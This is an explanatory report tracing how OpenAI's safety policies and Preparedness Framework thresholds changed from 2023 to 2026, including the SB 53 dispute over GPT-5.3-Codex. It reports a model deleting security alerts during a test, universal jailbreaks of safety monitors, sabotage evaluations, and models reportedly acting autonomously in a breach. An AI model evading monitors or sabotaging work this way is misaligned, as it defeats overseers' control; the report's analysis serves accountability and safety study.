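Trackers do this automatically by saving a copy of the page at intervals and recording the time. They can also compute a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if even one character of the text does. When two hashes differ, the tracker compares the copies sentence by sentence and lists what was added, removed or changed. Public archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine can provide an independent copy if they saved the page at the right time.

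ConductAtlas (2026), a tracker of company policies, compared copies of OpenAI's privacy policy from 6 and 10 March 2026. OpenAI edited the policy sometime between those dates. Several sections had disappeared, including those on security and children, but OpenAI had merged or moved their content. A reader who saw only the list of deletions might have thought the protections were gone.

The number of edited sentences does not reliably indicate how important a change is. ConductAtlas found 11 modified sentences in OpenAI's privacy policy on 9 July 2026 and 11 more on 11 September. It judged the July changes immaterial, even though OpenAI had also added six sentences and removed two. It rated the September changes medium severity because they included new disclosures about the collection of advertising data. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) records a change on 12 July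 to the page for OpenAI's legal framework on severe risks. OpenAI had removed the title from the opening line and added a loading indicator.

Trackers also miss changes. ConductAtlas has followed OpenAI only since March 2026, and its summary of the first seven months, *OpenAI · Governance* (2026), counts six significant changes. It rated two as negative for consumers and four as neutral, but readers can learn little about catastrophic risk from these ratings. Somantix Ledger (2026), which checks more than 235 documents a day, warns that it may miss or misinterpret something vital. A tracker that watched only the file containing the 2023 framework would have missed the 2025 rewrite, because that file didn't change.

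The Midas Project focuses on AI companies' safety promises, which it monitors in a section of its website called Watchtower. The group is a non-profit founded in early 2024, and most participants in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. Because it campaigns against some practices of the companies it watches, its explanations of their motives warrant some caution, but a dated copy of the old text is good evidence regardless of who saved it.

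In March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had deleted from its website several voluntary commitments made with the Biden administration in 2023, including promises to share information on managing AI risks. Anthropic appears to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, as People of Color in Tech reported in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

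The deletion doesn't prove that Clark was wrong. A company may remove a promise because it plans to break it, or because someone is tidying an old page. Determining whether the company's behaviour changed along with the text requires other evidence, such as what it did the next time the promise applied.

### Edits to OpenAI's other pages

Besides removing the "not a frontier model" line from the GPT-4.5 card and correcting the deep research card, OpenAI edited its usage policies in January 2024, a change that affected every customer. Until 10 January, the policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The edited version still told users not to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it dropped the general ban on military use. *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for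 "Military and Warfare"*, an Intercept article republished by Reader Supported News, described the deletion as unannounced.

OpenAI said it had rewritten the page to make it "clearer", but the new text also permits more. An army using a chatbot for paperwork would have broken the old rule but could probably comply with the new one, while someone using it to design a missile would break both. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thought the remaining language was vague and left it unclear how OpenAI would enforce the policy.

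This edit didn't alter any Preparedness threshold, and the 2023 version of the framework still applied in full. The edit became more relevant in 2025, when OpenAI cited its usage policies as one of the protections that would replace the persuasion category. By then, OpenAI had already removed an explicit prohibition from those policies without announcing it.

OpenAI also cited its Model Spec as a protection against political persuasion. It revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI announced the revision and published a change log, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), found that one entry understated the changes. OpenAI described some removals as "deleting style guidance", though they included whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, which Mowshowitz argued were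 not matters of style.

OpenAI was more candid about another change in the same log. It stated that the principle requiring a model to control and communicate the side effects of its actions was now a user-level principle, so users can override it. Mowshowitz was sorry about this, although it may make little practical difference given what users could already do.

Commentators drew the broadest conclusions from an edit to OpenAI's mission statement. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profit accountability at Tufts University, noticed it in OpenAI's 2024 tax filing, released in November 2025. He described it in an article that Mint republished as *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. In the 2023 statement, OpenAI aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The new statement, quoted by Dagens in *OpenAI drops 'safely'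 from mission statement after for-profit restructuring*, is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

Ebrahim thought this and OpenAI's other changes showed it was putting profits ahead of safety. He noted that the new wording coincided with OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional for-profit business, under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI has said its goal stayed the same when the wording changed. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported the removal as part of a longer series of revisions.

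OpenAI had already opened the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework with almost exactly the same sentence, six months before the agreement with the attorneys general, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. The next sentence in that version committed the company to "safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems". Ebrahim may still be right about OpenAI's priorities, but the missing word is poor evidence for that view.

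## Biological and chemical thresholds and the first High classification, July 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI also removed two routes from its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and the change log mentions neither. OpenAI announced the new levels under the label "Clarified capability levels". It also moved nuclear and radiological threats to the Research Categories, so the biological and chemical category now covers a model's ability to speed up research in those two fields and open it to more people, including by helping with laboratory work.

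### What each level covers

Both versions of the framework grade a model by which people it helps and what they could then make. A "known" threat, such as a recognised pathogen, already exists, while a "novel" one is new.

| What the model makes possible | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| An expert creates a known threat | Medium | Below High |
| Someone with basic training creates a known threat | High | High |
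| Anyone at all creates a known threat | Critical | High |
| An expert develops a weaker novel threat | High | Below High |
| An expert develops a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |
| The model, connected to equipment, makes a biological threat without human help | Critical | Critical |
| The same for a chemical threat | Critical | Not mentioned, probably High |

The change in the third row clearly loosens the framework. A model that could guide someone with no training is more dangerous than one whose user needs some background in biology, but OpenAI now gives both the same level. In 2023 the first model would have been Critical, and OpenAI would have had to reduce its risk before developing it further. The change does fit the new general definition of Critical, which requires a new kind of threat, because giving more people access to a known pathogen doesn't create one.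 The two models also arguably pose similar risks in practice, since anyone who can follow months of laboratory instructions has acquired some training along the way.

The fourth row leaves a gap between High and Critical. Suppose a model could help a trained virologist develop a new pathogen that might kill several thousand people. Those deaths would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but High covers only known threats. Critical requires a "highly dangerous" novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the top class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and OpenAI justifies that threshold by citing the potential for millions of deaths. The model therefore reaches neither threshold unless it can also help novices.

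In 2023, OpenAI had a good reason to rate a model High if it could help experts invent a weak novel threat. It called such a threat a "leading indicator" of catastrophic novel threats, against which vaccines and other defences would be much weaker or wouldn't exist. Without this route to High, a model that gets steadily better at helping experts invent threats could go from no level straight to Critical.

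How much this matters depends on the model. A general chatbot that can help a virologist invent a new threat can almost certainly help a biology student make a known one, so it would already be classified as High. That is less certain for a specialised design tool whose output only an expert can use. SAG could also rely on the broader general definition of Critical, but it would have to set aside the more specific wording.

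OpenAI has since begun testing for something like the missing early warning. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test that requires the model to develop new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, such as predicting a protein's stability. OpenAI grades each method's performance and novelty separately, reasoning that scientific creativity could open dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. It calls the test exploratory, so a high score presumably has no fixed consequence.

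### The fixed 2021 baseline

In 2025, OpenAI defined High as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. "Counterfactual" means that only the help the model adds is counted, so instructions a student could have found in a library don't count. The 2023 phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" also implied a comparison, but OpenAI gave no date for the baseline. The 2023 framework described a model at the lowest level as no more useful than "existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines.

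As in the "net new" criterion, the fixed 2021 baseline stops small gains from adding up unnoticed. By 2025, "existing resources" included earlier chatbots, so a baseline that included them would rise as models improved. Suppose a novice with 2021 tools can work out 20% of the steps in a difficult procedure, four successive models raise this to 28%, 36%, 44% and 52%, and OpenAI considers a gain of 25 points meaningful. If each model is compared with the one before it, every gain is only 8 points and no model is classified as High. Compared with the 2021 tools, the fourth model adds 32 points and is classified as High.

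The fixed date therefore makes the threshold stricter, at least if the old text is read as letting the standard shift over time. It also means that OpenAI's model stays High even if a competitor gives away a model that offers the same help, although the provisions on marginal risk may let OpenAI weaken the safeguards.

The word "unlimited", by contrast, makes the model's contribution look slightly smaller, because it implies that the novice has access to every database and journal that existed in 2021, including those an ordinary person couldn't have afforded. The baseline will also become harder to test against, because researchers can forbid a control group to use chatbots but can't give it the internet of 2021.

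### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI first applied the High level on 17 July 2025, three months after rewriting the framework, when it launched ChatGPT agent. The product combined deep research with Operator, a tool that controls a web browser, and could carry out long tasks such as planning a trip or building a spreadsheet. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition, but was taking "a precautionary approach".

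Earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and the agent was a little better. OpenAI believed that recent improvements, even if each looked minor, could together carry a model over the threshold. The fixed baseline follows the same logic, but in this case nobody could say exactly where the threshold was.

The test results were mixed:

- On open-ended questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory protocol, the agent scored higher than earlier models but below the median of 42% for scientists with PhDs.
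- On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print, no model beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. All of them beat 63%, the score at the 80th percentile of individual experts.
- SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, chose ten very hard questions that called for a thorough literature search. The agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. The comparison favours the agent somewhat, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong.
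- Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. Undergraduates would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and some of the model's errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months.
- Other experts tried to get help with designing novel threats. They rated none of these attempts Critical.

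OpenAI also ran a study with novices, who were contractors with a background in science or engineering outside biology. Each took two one-hour written quizzes about known biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On the first topic, those with ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5% and those without it averaged 44.7%. On the second, the averages were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without.

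The study is a poor test of whether the agent was High. OpenAI designed it to detect only a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations, so a smaller benefit could have gone unnoticed. The participants used a pre-release version of the product, and OpenAI reported the result as evidence about its safeguards, so low scores may mean the safeguards worked. Participants with no biology background may also fall short of the framework's "novice", who has a basic *relevant* technical background. Finally, the study used a written quiz, which doesn't show what someone could do in a laboratory.

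In the card, OpenAI paraphrased its threshold as helping a novice "to create severe biological harm". The framework's wording, "known biological or chemical threats", is broader because a known threat might kill dozens of people instead of thousands. The difference had no effect here because OpenAI applied the safeguards anyway, but in a close case the paraphrase would be harder to meet than the definition.

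The safeguards went further than the threshold required. OpenAI planned for two kinds of misuse of the agent. The first was the kind described in the High definition, which OpenAI called the "threshold of record". The second, which outside specialists had raised as a concern, was helping experts create, modify or use known threats. This second kind is very close to the Medium level of 2023, which OpenAI had dropped three months earlier. Modifying a known threat is also similar to creating a weaker novel one, which the thresholds didn't cover, although OpenAI didn't describe it that way.

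### Reactions

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the decision on social media, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*. He wasn't certain that the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections. He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skill, and that the agent could provide some of the missing knowledge.

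Nikki Teran of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence. In the organisation's blog, *Risky Business*, she called this the kind of precaution that new technologies need and an example for other developers. She reserved judgement on the safeguards and wanted to know how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who asked for fuller access, and how quickly it would catch someone who kept probing.

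Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* also gave OpenAI credit, but expressed concern that the public had to rely on "the good graces of AI companies". A week earlier, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had released Grok 4 without any safety information. Transformer's concern applies to OpenAI as well, because a company can decide not to take voluntary precautions.

Some coverage missed the distinction between treating a model as High and finding that it is. Nolan wrote that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, though she quoted OpenAI's caveat further down. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) gave designing a virus as an example of the harm, but High covers known threats, and a newly designed virus would fall under Critical, if it fits either threshold. The confusion is partly a result of OpenAI's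 method, because the "High" label on a system card doesn't show whether OpenAI has strong evidence of the capability or is applying the label as a precaution.

### When OpenAI cannot rule a threshold out

OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5's reasoning model the following month, and it described the practice in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It explained that "out of an abundance of caution" it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It also noted that some tests can rule out a capability but can't establish that a model has it, which is also true of AISI's replication tests.

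The written definition applies High to a model that *can* give novices meaningful help. Read strictly, it requires somebody to show that the model can do so. This standard takes effect sooner because it treats a model as High until somebody shows that it can't give that help.

Suppose OpenAI's experts put the chance that five successive models meet the definition at 2%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. If OpenAI acts once a model is more likely than not to qualify, the fourth model is the first to need High safeguards. If it acts whenever the chance is above 5%, the second and third models are also released with these safeguards, some of which may not have been necessary.

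OpenAI tuned ChatGPT agent's monitors to catch as much dangerous content as possible and accepted that they would sometimes block legitimate work, mostly that of biologists. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second-stage monitor caught 84% of the content it was meant to catch, but about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. This caution still seems justified when the alternative is to find out after release that a model met the High threshold.

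The scoring can be cautious in the same way. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved biology organisations that refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it scored 78.3% on a test of risky biological knowledge, where the indicative threshold for High is 80%. Because a refusal may hide knowledge, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct, which was 85.0%. With that adjustment the model passed the High thresholds on three of four tests. OpenAI kept it at High, a rating that by then was based on much more than being unable to rule out High capability.

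None of this obliges OpenAI to be cautious next time. The May 2026 sentence is in the past tense and begins with "For example", so it only describes what the company has done. It is also in a legal document separate from the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of the framework leaves the decision to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If SAG is unsure, it can ask for deeper research, but the framework doesn't specify how OpenAI should treat the model in the meantime.

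"Rule out" is also imprecise. Nobody can rule out a capability completely, so someone has to decide how small the remaining chance must be, and OpenAI gives no figure. Given the same results, two careful people could disagree about whether a 5% chance is low enough.

The incentive to stretch the phrase grows with the burden of applying it. A High rating became less burdensome after the first case, because OpenAI could reuse most of the agent's safeguards for later models. A precautionary Critical rating, however, could halt work on OpenAI's most valuable project. In one case, OpenAI did warn that a model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity before it had the evidence to confirm it.

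## The first model treated as High in cybersecurity, February 2026

OpenAI first applied the High cybersecurity level on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The release started a dispute about one row of a table in the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. California had just begun requiring large AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks, so the dispute was also about whether OpenAI had broken the law.

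### Why OpenAI chose High

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI therefore took the precaution of treating the model as High, as it had with ChatGPT agent in biology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, put it more strongly on X, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

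OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It chose one test for each skill and set a threshold for it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet all three thresholds.

- **Professional hacking puzzles:** The model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
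- **CVE-Bench:** The model has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI uses this test to measure consistency.
- **Cyber Range:** The model has to carry out a whole attack on an imitation computer network. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex 8.

Most of the improvement was therefore in Cyber Range. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, get a copy of the program, find its flaw and exploit it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many security alerts that the exercise blocked it from continuing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task, which OpenAI hadn't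 anticipated.

OpenAI treated success on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High. Cyber Range has no defenders who might interrupt an attack, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 tries. Passing therefore doesn't show that a model can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", as the threshold requires.

In a less alarming outside test by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't complete any of the multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the model as "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and the High level as a conservative choice. If that is right, either GPT-5.3-Codex was still below High or the earlier models were closer to High than OpenAI's ratings suggested. Treating the model as High was a reasonable precaution in either case, and Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI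 for it in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

### The safeguards OpenAI applied

The 2025 version lists four guidelines for a model that is High in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported work on all of them, but it did not claim to have met the one on misalignment.

| Guideline | What OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|
| Security controls that meet the High standard | Access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring |
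| Safeguards against misuse, for external deployment | Training to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring, action against suspicious accounts, and identity checks for some users |
| Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring of internal use after the fact, which OpenAI did not consider adequate for a Safeguards Report |
| Contributions to cyberdefence | A trusted-access programme for defenders, and free use of its security agent for some open-source projects |

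OpenAI used several protections against misuse. One monitor picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower one rates how dangerous they are. OpenAI then sends some high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety* page for software developers. Any logged-in user could at first use the model's advanced hacking abilities, but frequent users of those abilities had to verify their identity.

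These safeguards had known weaknesses. In 1,375 hours of attacks on the slower monitor, testers found six universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six dangerous requests OpenAI had supplied. AISI developed a universal jailbreak that used a single message in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests.

OpenAI decided the testers' jailbreaks should not block the release, partly because anyone using one would still face account monitoring. Mowshowitz thought this amounted to hoping that attacks would remain inconvenient and that highly skilled people would mostly not try. The framework doesn't specify how many jailbreaks would be too many, so an outsider can question OpenAI's judgement but can't show that it broke a rule.

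### The disputed row

The guideline on misalignment is more definite. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that High cyber capability would "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. A misaligned model might, for example, sabotage research or escape from its sandbox.

The neighbouring cell describes the risks of High capability in two paragraphs. One covers attackers who use a model to automate and scale their attacks. The other covers models that could get past OpenAI's own sandboxing or monitoring, and begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

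In a short note in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the clause's wording was ambiguous and might suggest that every High cyber model needed these safeguards before internal deployment. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and it promised to make the condition more explicit in future versions.

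The Midas Project rejected this interpretation. It alleged that OpenAI had released a High model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required, and had therefore broken California law. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws", and that the model had completed its full testing and governance process.

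### Testing both readings against the text

The best argument for OpenAI's reading is the heading of the guidelines column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If each safeguard addresses a risk in the same row, the misalignment safeguards address the danger of a model getting past OpenAI's controls. The text mentions that danger only together with long-range autonomy, so a model without that autonomy would give OpenAI no such risk to guard against. This reading also fits how OpenAI chooses safeguards, which starts with working out how harm could happen in a particular deployment.

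The table's layout nevertheless supports the Midas Project's reading. It has separate columns for the threshold, the risk and the required safeguards. In the other rows, a model that reaches the threshold triggers the safeguards, and the risk column explains why they matter. In biology, for instance, the risk is terrorism by "non-state actors", but the safeguards apply whether or not OpenAI has found a terrorist among its customers. OpenAI also wrote a condition into the disputed guideline itself, which applies only to "large-scale internal deployment", and it could have added long-range autonomy there if it had wanted that to be a condition too.

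The table of Research Categories has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which makes OpenAI's reading harder to defend. As a potential response, the entry lists requiring a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category. This presumably applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy, because otherwise every model that OpenAI treated as High in biology would have needed a report too. The entry would then already cover a High cyber model with long-range autonomy, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity guideline would add little except to turn a potential response into a firm one. The Midas Project reads the guideline as extending the duty to High cyber models without that autonomy.

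An appendix to the 2025 version also suggests that the requirement can apply to models without autonomy. It lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI could use to *meet* the requirement, and that argument would hardly ever be useful if the requirement never applied to such models.

So the text supports the Midas Project's reading better, though OpenAI may well have meant what it now says it meant. On a literal reading, the rule applied to every High cyber model until the note in the card loosened it to cover only some of them, even though OpenAI presented the note as a clarification.

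In practice, the two readings differ mainly in how much OpenAI has to prove. OpenAI needed a Safeguards Report under the Midas Project's reading, but could have relied on good tests showing that the model lacked autonomy. Under its own reading, OpenAI could skip the report if it judged that the model lacked autonomy. The outcome might have been much the same if the tests were reliable.

### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

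OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy, which it had made a Research Category ten months earlier. It relied instead on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of its experts, including SAG.

The available evidence was mixed:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
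- Irregular, by contrast, found that it consistently failed to reason coherently across the stages of an attack or to adapt when an early assumption was wrong.
- On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a version of OpenAI's command-line proxy, the model scored 77.3%, up from 64% for its predecessor, according to Mowshowitz.
- Apollo Research gave the model 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage machine-learning work, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo had instructed it to do this in short, simple tasks, but warned that such gains may weaken arguments that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough. OpenAI's case for not needing the safeguards was an argument of this kind.

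OpenAI also applied a different standard of proof to each ability. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of ability, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it did not "yet have evidence" that the model had it. Mowshowitz argued that even if OpenAI's reading was correct, the company should have applied the safeguards until it could rule out long-range autonomy.

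The definitions strengthen his argument. OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole attacks. Long-range autonomy is nearly the same ability, although it also includes tricking people when an attack requires it. It is hard to see how OpenAI could be unsure about automating attacks but confident about long-range autonomy.

OpenAI can answer that long-range autonomy has no threshold, so it had no defined level to rule out. It had also monitored internal use of its models for five months and thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low tendency towards misalignment. That evidence is useful, but OpenAI did not say that it had prepared a Safeguards Report for internal use, and it wrote that this monitoring would not prevent harm well enough to satisfy such a report.

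### What California law requires

Before 2026, outsiders could dispute OpenAI's interpretation of its own policy, but the argument would have ended there. California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law defines a frontier model by training compute. Its duties on safety frameworks apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

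The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the duties that matter here:

- **Publish and follow a framework.** A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. It has to cover thresholds, mitigations and the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.
- **Keep it up to date.** The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
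- **Report on each new model.** By the time of deployment, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. A system card can serve this purpose.
- **Report on internal use.** The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.
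- **Make no misleading claims.** The developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

The law lets the developer choose most of the specific safeguards. It doesn't require misalignment safeguards at any particular level of hacking ability, but a company that promises them in its framework has to provide them. Whether the company broke the law can therefore depend on what an ambiguous sentence in its voluntary policy means, and OpenAI no longer has the only say in that.

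The good-faith exemption covers a developer's statements about its compliance, but this section of the code has no similar exemption for failing to comply. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might excuse the note in the system card and its reply to the press, but would not obviously excuse the missing safeguards.

Under the rule on changes, OpenAI had nothing new to publish if the note only explained what the framework already meant. But if the note materially changed the framework, OpenAI had until 7 March 2026 to publish the modified text with a justification, and promising to be clearer in "future versions" would not have been enough.

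OpenAI could have avoided most of this by editing the guideline before it used the model widely. The section lets a company weaken a promise as long as it publishes and justifies the change. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. OpenAI also had some warning, since it had written in November 2025, in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that it expected its models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future".

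### How strong the legal case is

The allegation depends on the disputed wording, but the state would also have to show that the 2025 version was the framework OpenAI had to follow under SB 53, and that GPT-5.3-Codex was trained with enough compute to count as a frontier model. OpenAI did not contest either point in the reply that Nolan reported.

The state would also need evidence of large-scale internal deployment, because the guideline concerns use inside the company, not the public release. Such deployment seems likely. OpenAI described a monitoring system that covered all internal use of Codex with its standard tools, and its developers said the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug its training. The relevant date may therefore be earlier than 5 February.

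None of the published opinions came from a disinterested lawyer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. He knows the law well, but he has an interest in seeing SB 53 enforced, because a bill analysis for the California Legislature lists Encode as one of the three organisations behind it. Mowshowitz, who is not a lawyer, also found the wording unambiguous and believed OpenAI had violated its framework. He reported that Steven Adler had looked into OpenAI's explanations and found them unconvincing.

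The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan wrote that penalties could reach millions of dollars. Lawmakers had cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million while drafting the bill, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. A total in the millions would therefore presumably require several violations.

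Mowshowitz doubted that fines of this size would change OpenAI's behaviour. He wrote that he wouldn't have delayed the release by even a day to avoid one, and he thought the main benefit was that the public easily understands an accusation of lawbreaking. He also noted that under SB 53, the state can punish OpenAI for having made a good commitment and for being honest about not meeting it. A company that promised less, or more vaguely, would be at less risk of punishment. This is a weakness of the law, although the duty to publish and justify changes makes it harder for a company to weaken its existing promises unnoticed.

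The Midas Project repeated its charge after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. The models involved had reportedly operated by themselves for days, and Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy. "Where are the safeguards now," he asked in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). His argument was stronger because it no longer depended on how one reads the table. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6, one of the models in the breach, as High in cybersecurity. If GPT-5.6 also had long-range autonomy, OpenAI's own reading required the misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use.

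## The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 and its separate definitions

California requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and in February 2026 the Midas Project interpreted this as applying to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the 20-page Frontier Governance Framework, which states that it is the company's framework under the California law. It also serves as the public summary of the safety framework OpenAI keeps under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can adopt the Code's commitments to show that they comply with the AI Act. The full EU framework may contain commitments that are not public.

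OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. In its announcement, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" and said the Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of it to specific legal duties.

The two documents also cover different models. The Frontier Governance Framework applies only to models that meet the laws' definitions, which depend on training compute, and mainly to those OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. If OpenAI had a model that could help someone make a pathogen but used it only internally, most of the framework would not apply, though its security measures for unreleased models would. The Preparedness Framework would apply if the model was a significant new agent,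 or if OpenAI forecast a severe risk before release.

### Fifty deaths or thousands

The Frontier Governance Framework's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. These figures match California's definition of catastrophic risk. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's thresholds are 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial damage.

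Suppose an attacker uses a model to break into a chemical plant's control system and causes an explosion that kills 80 people and destroys $2 billion of property. Either figure is enough for the incident to meet the legal definition, but both are far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.

Harm can also count as severe under the Preparedness Framework without reaching the legal figures, because those figures apply to one incident at a time. If a model helped 200 unconnected poisoners who each killed 20 people, the 4,000 deaths would count as severe harm under the Framework, although no single incident killed more than 50. OpenAI could still treat this as a systemic risk, since its legal definition covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" in general and gives the California figures as one case.

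### A lower definition of harm with the same thresholds

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses numbered tiers instead of High and Critical. Tiers 2 and 3 for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons largely repeat the thresholds OpenAI set in April 2025.

| Area | 2025 level | 2026 tier | Change in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High | Tier 2 | Adds "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
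| Cybersecurity | Critical | Tier 3 | None of substance |
| Biology and chemistry | High | Tier 2 | None of substance |
| Biology and chemistry | Critical | Tier 3 | None of substance |

The added phrase could make Tier 2 in cybersecurity slightly narrower than High. A model that helped only a large intelligence service scale up its attacks would count as High but might not reach Tier 2.

OpenAI also gives examples for each tier. For Tier 2 in cybersecurity, they include finding and exploiting flaws in technically novel ways, running long stealthy campaigns or short aggressive ones, and performing consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. These examples resemble the three skills that OpenAI had tested in GPT-5.3-Codex, so they are probably a better guide than the 2025 text to how the company interprets High.

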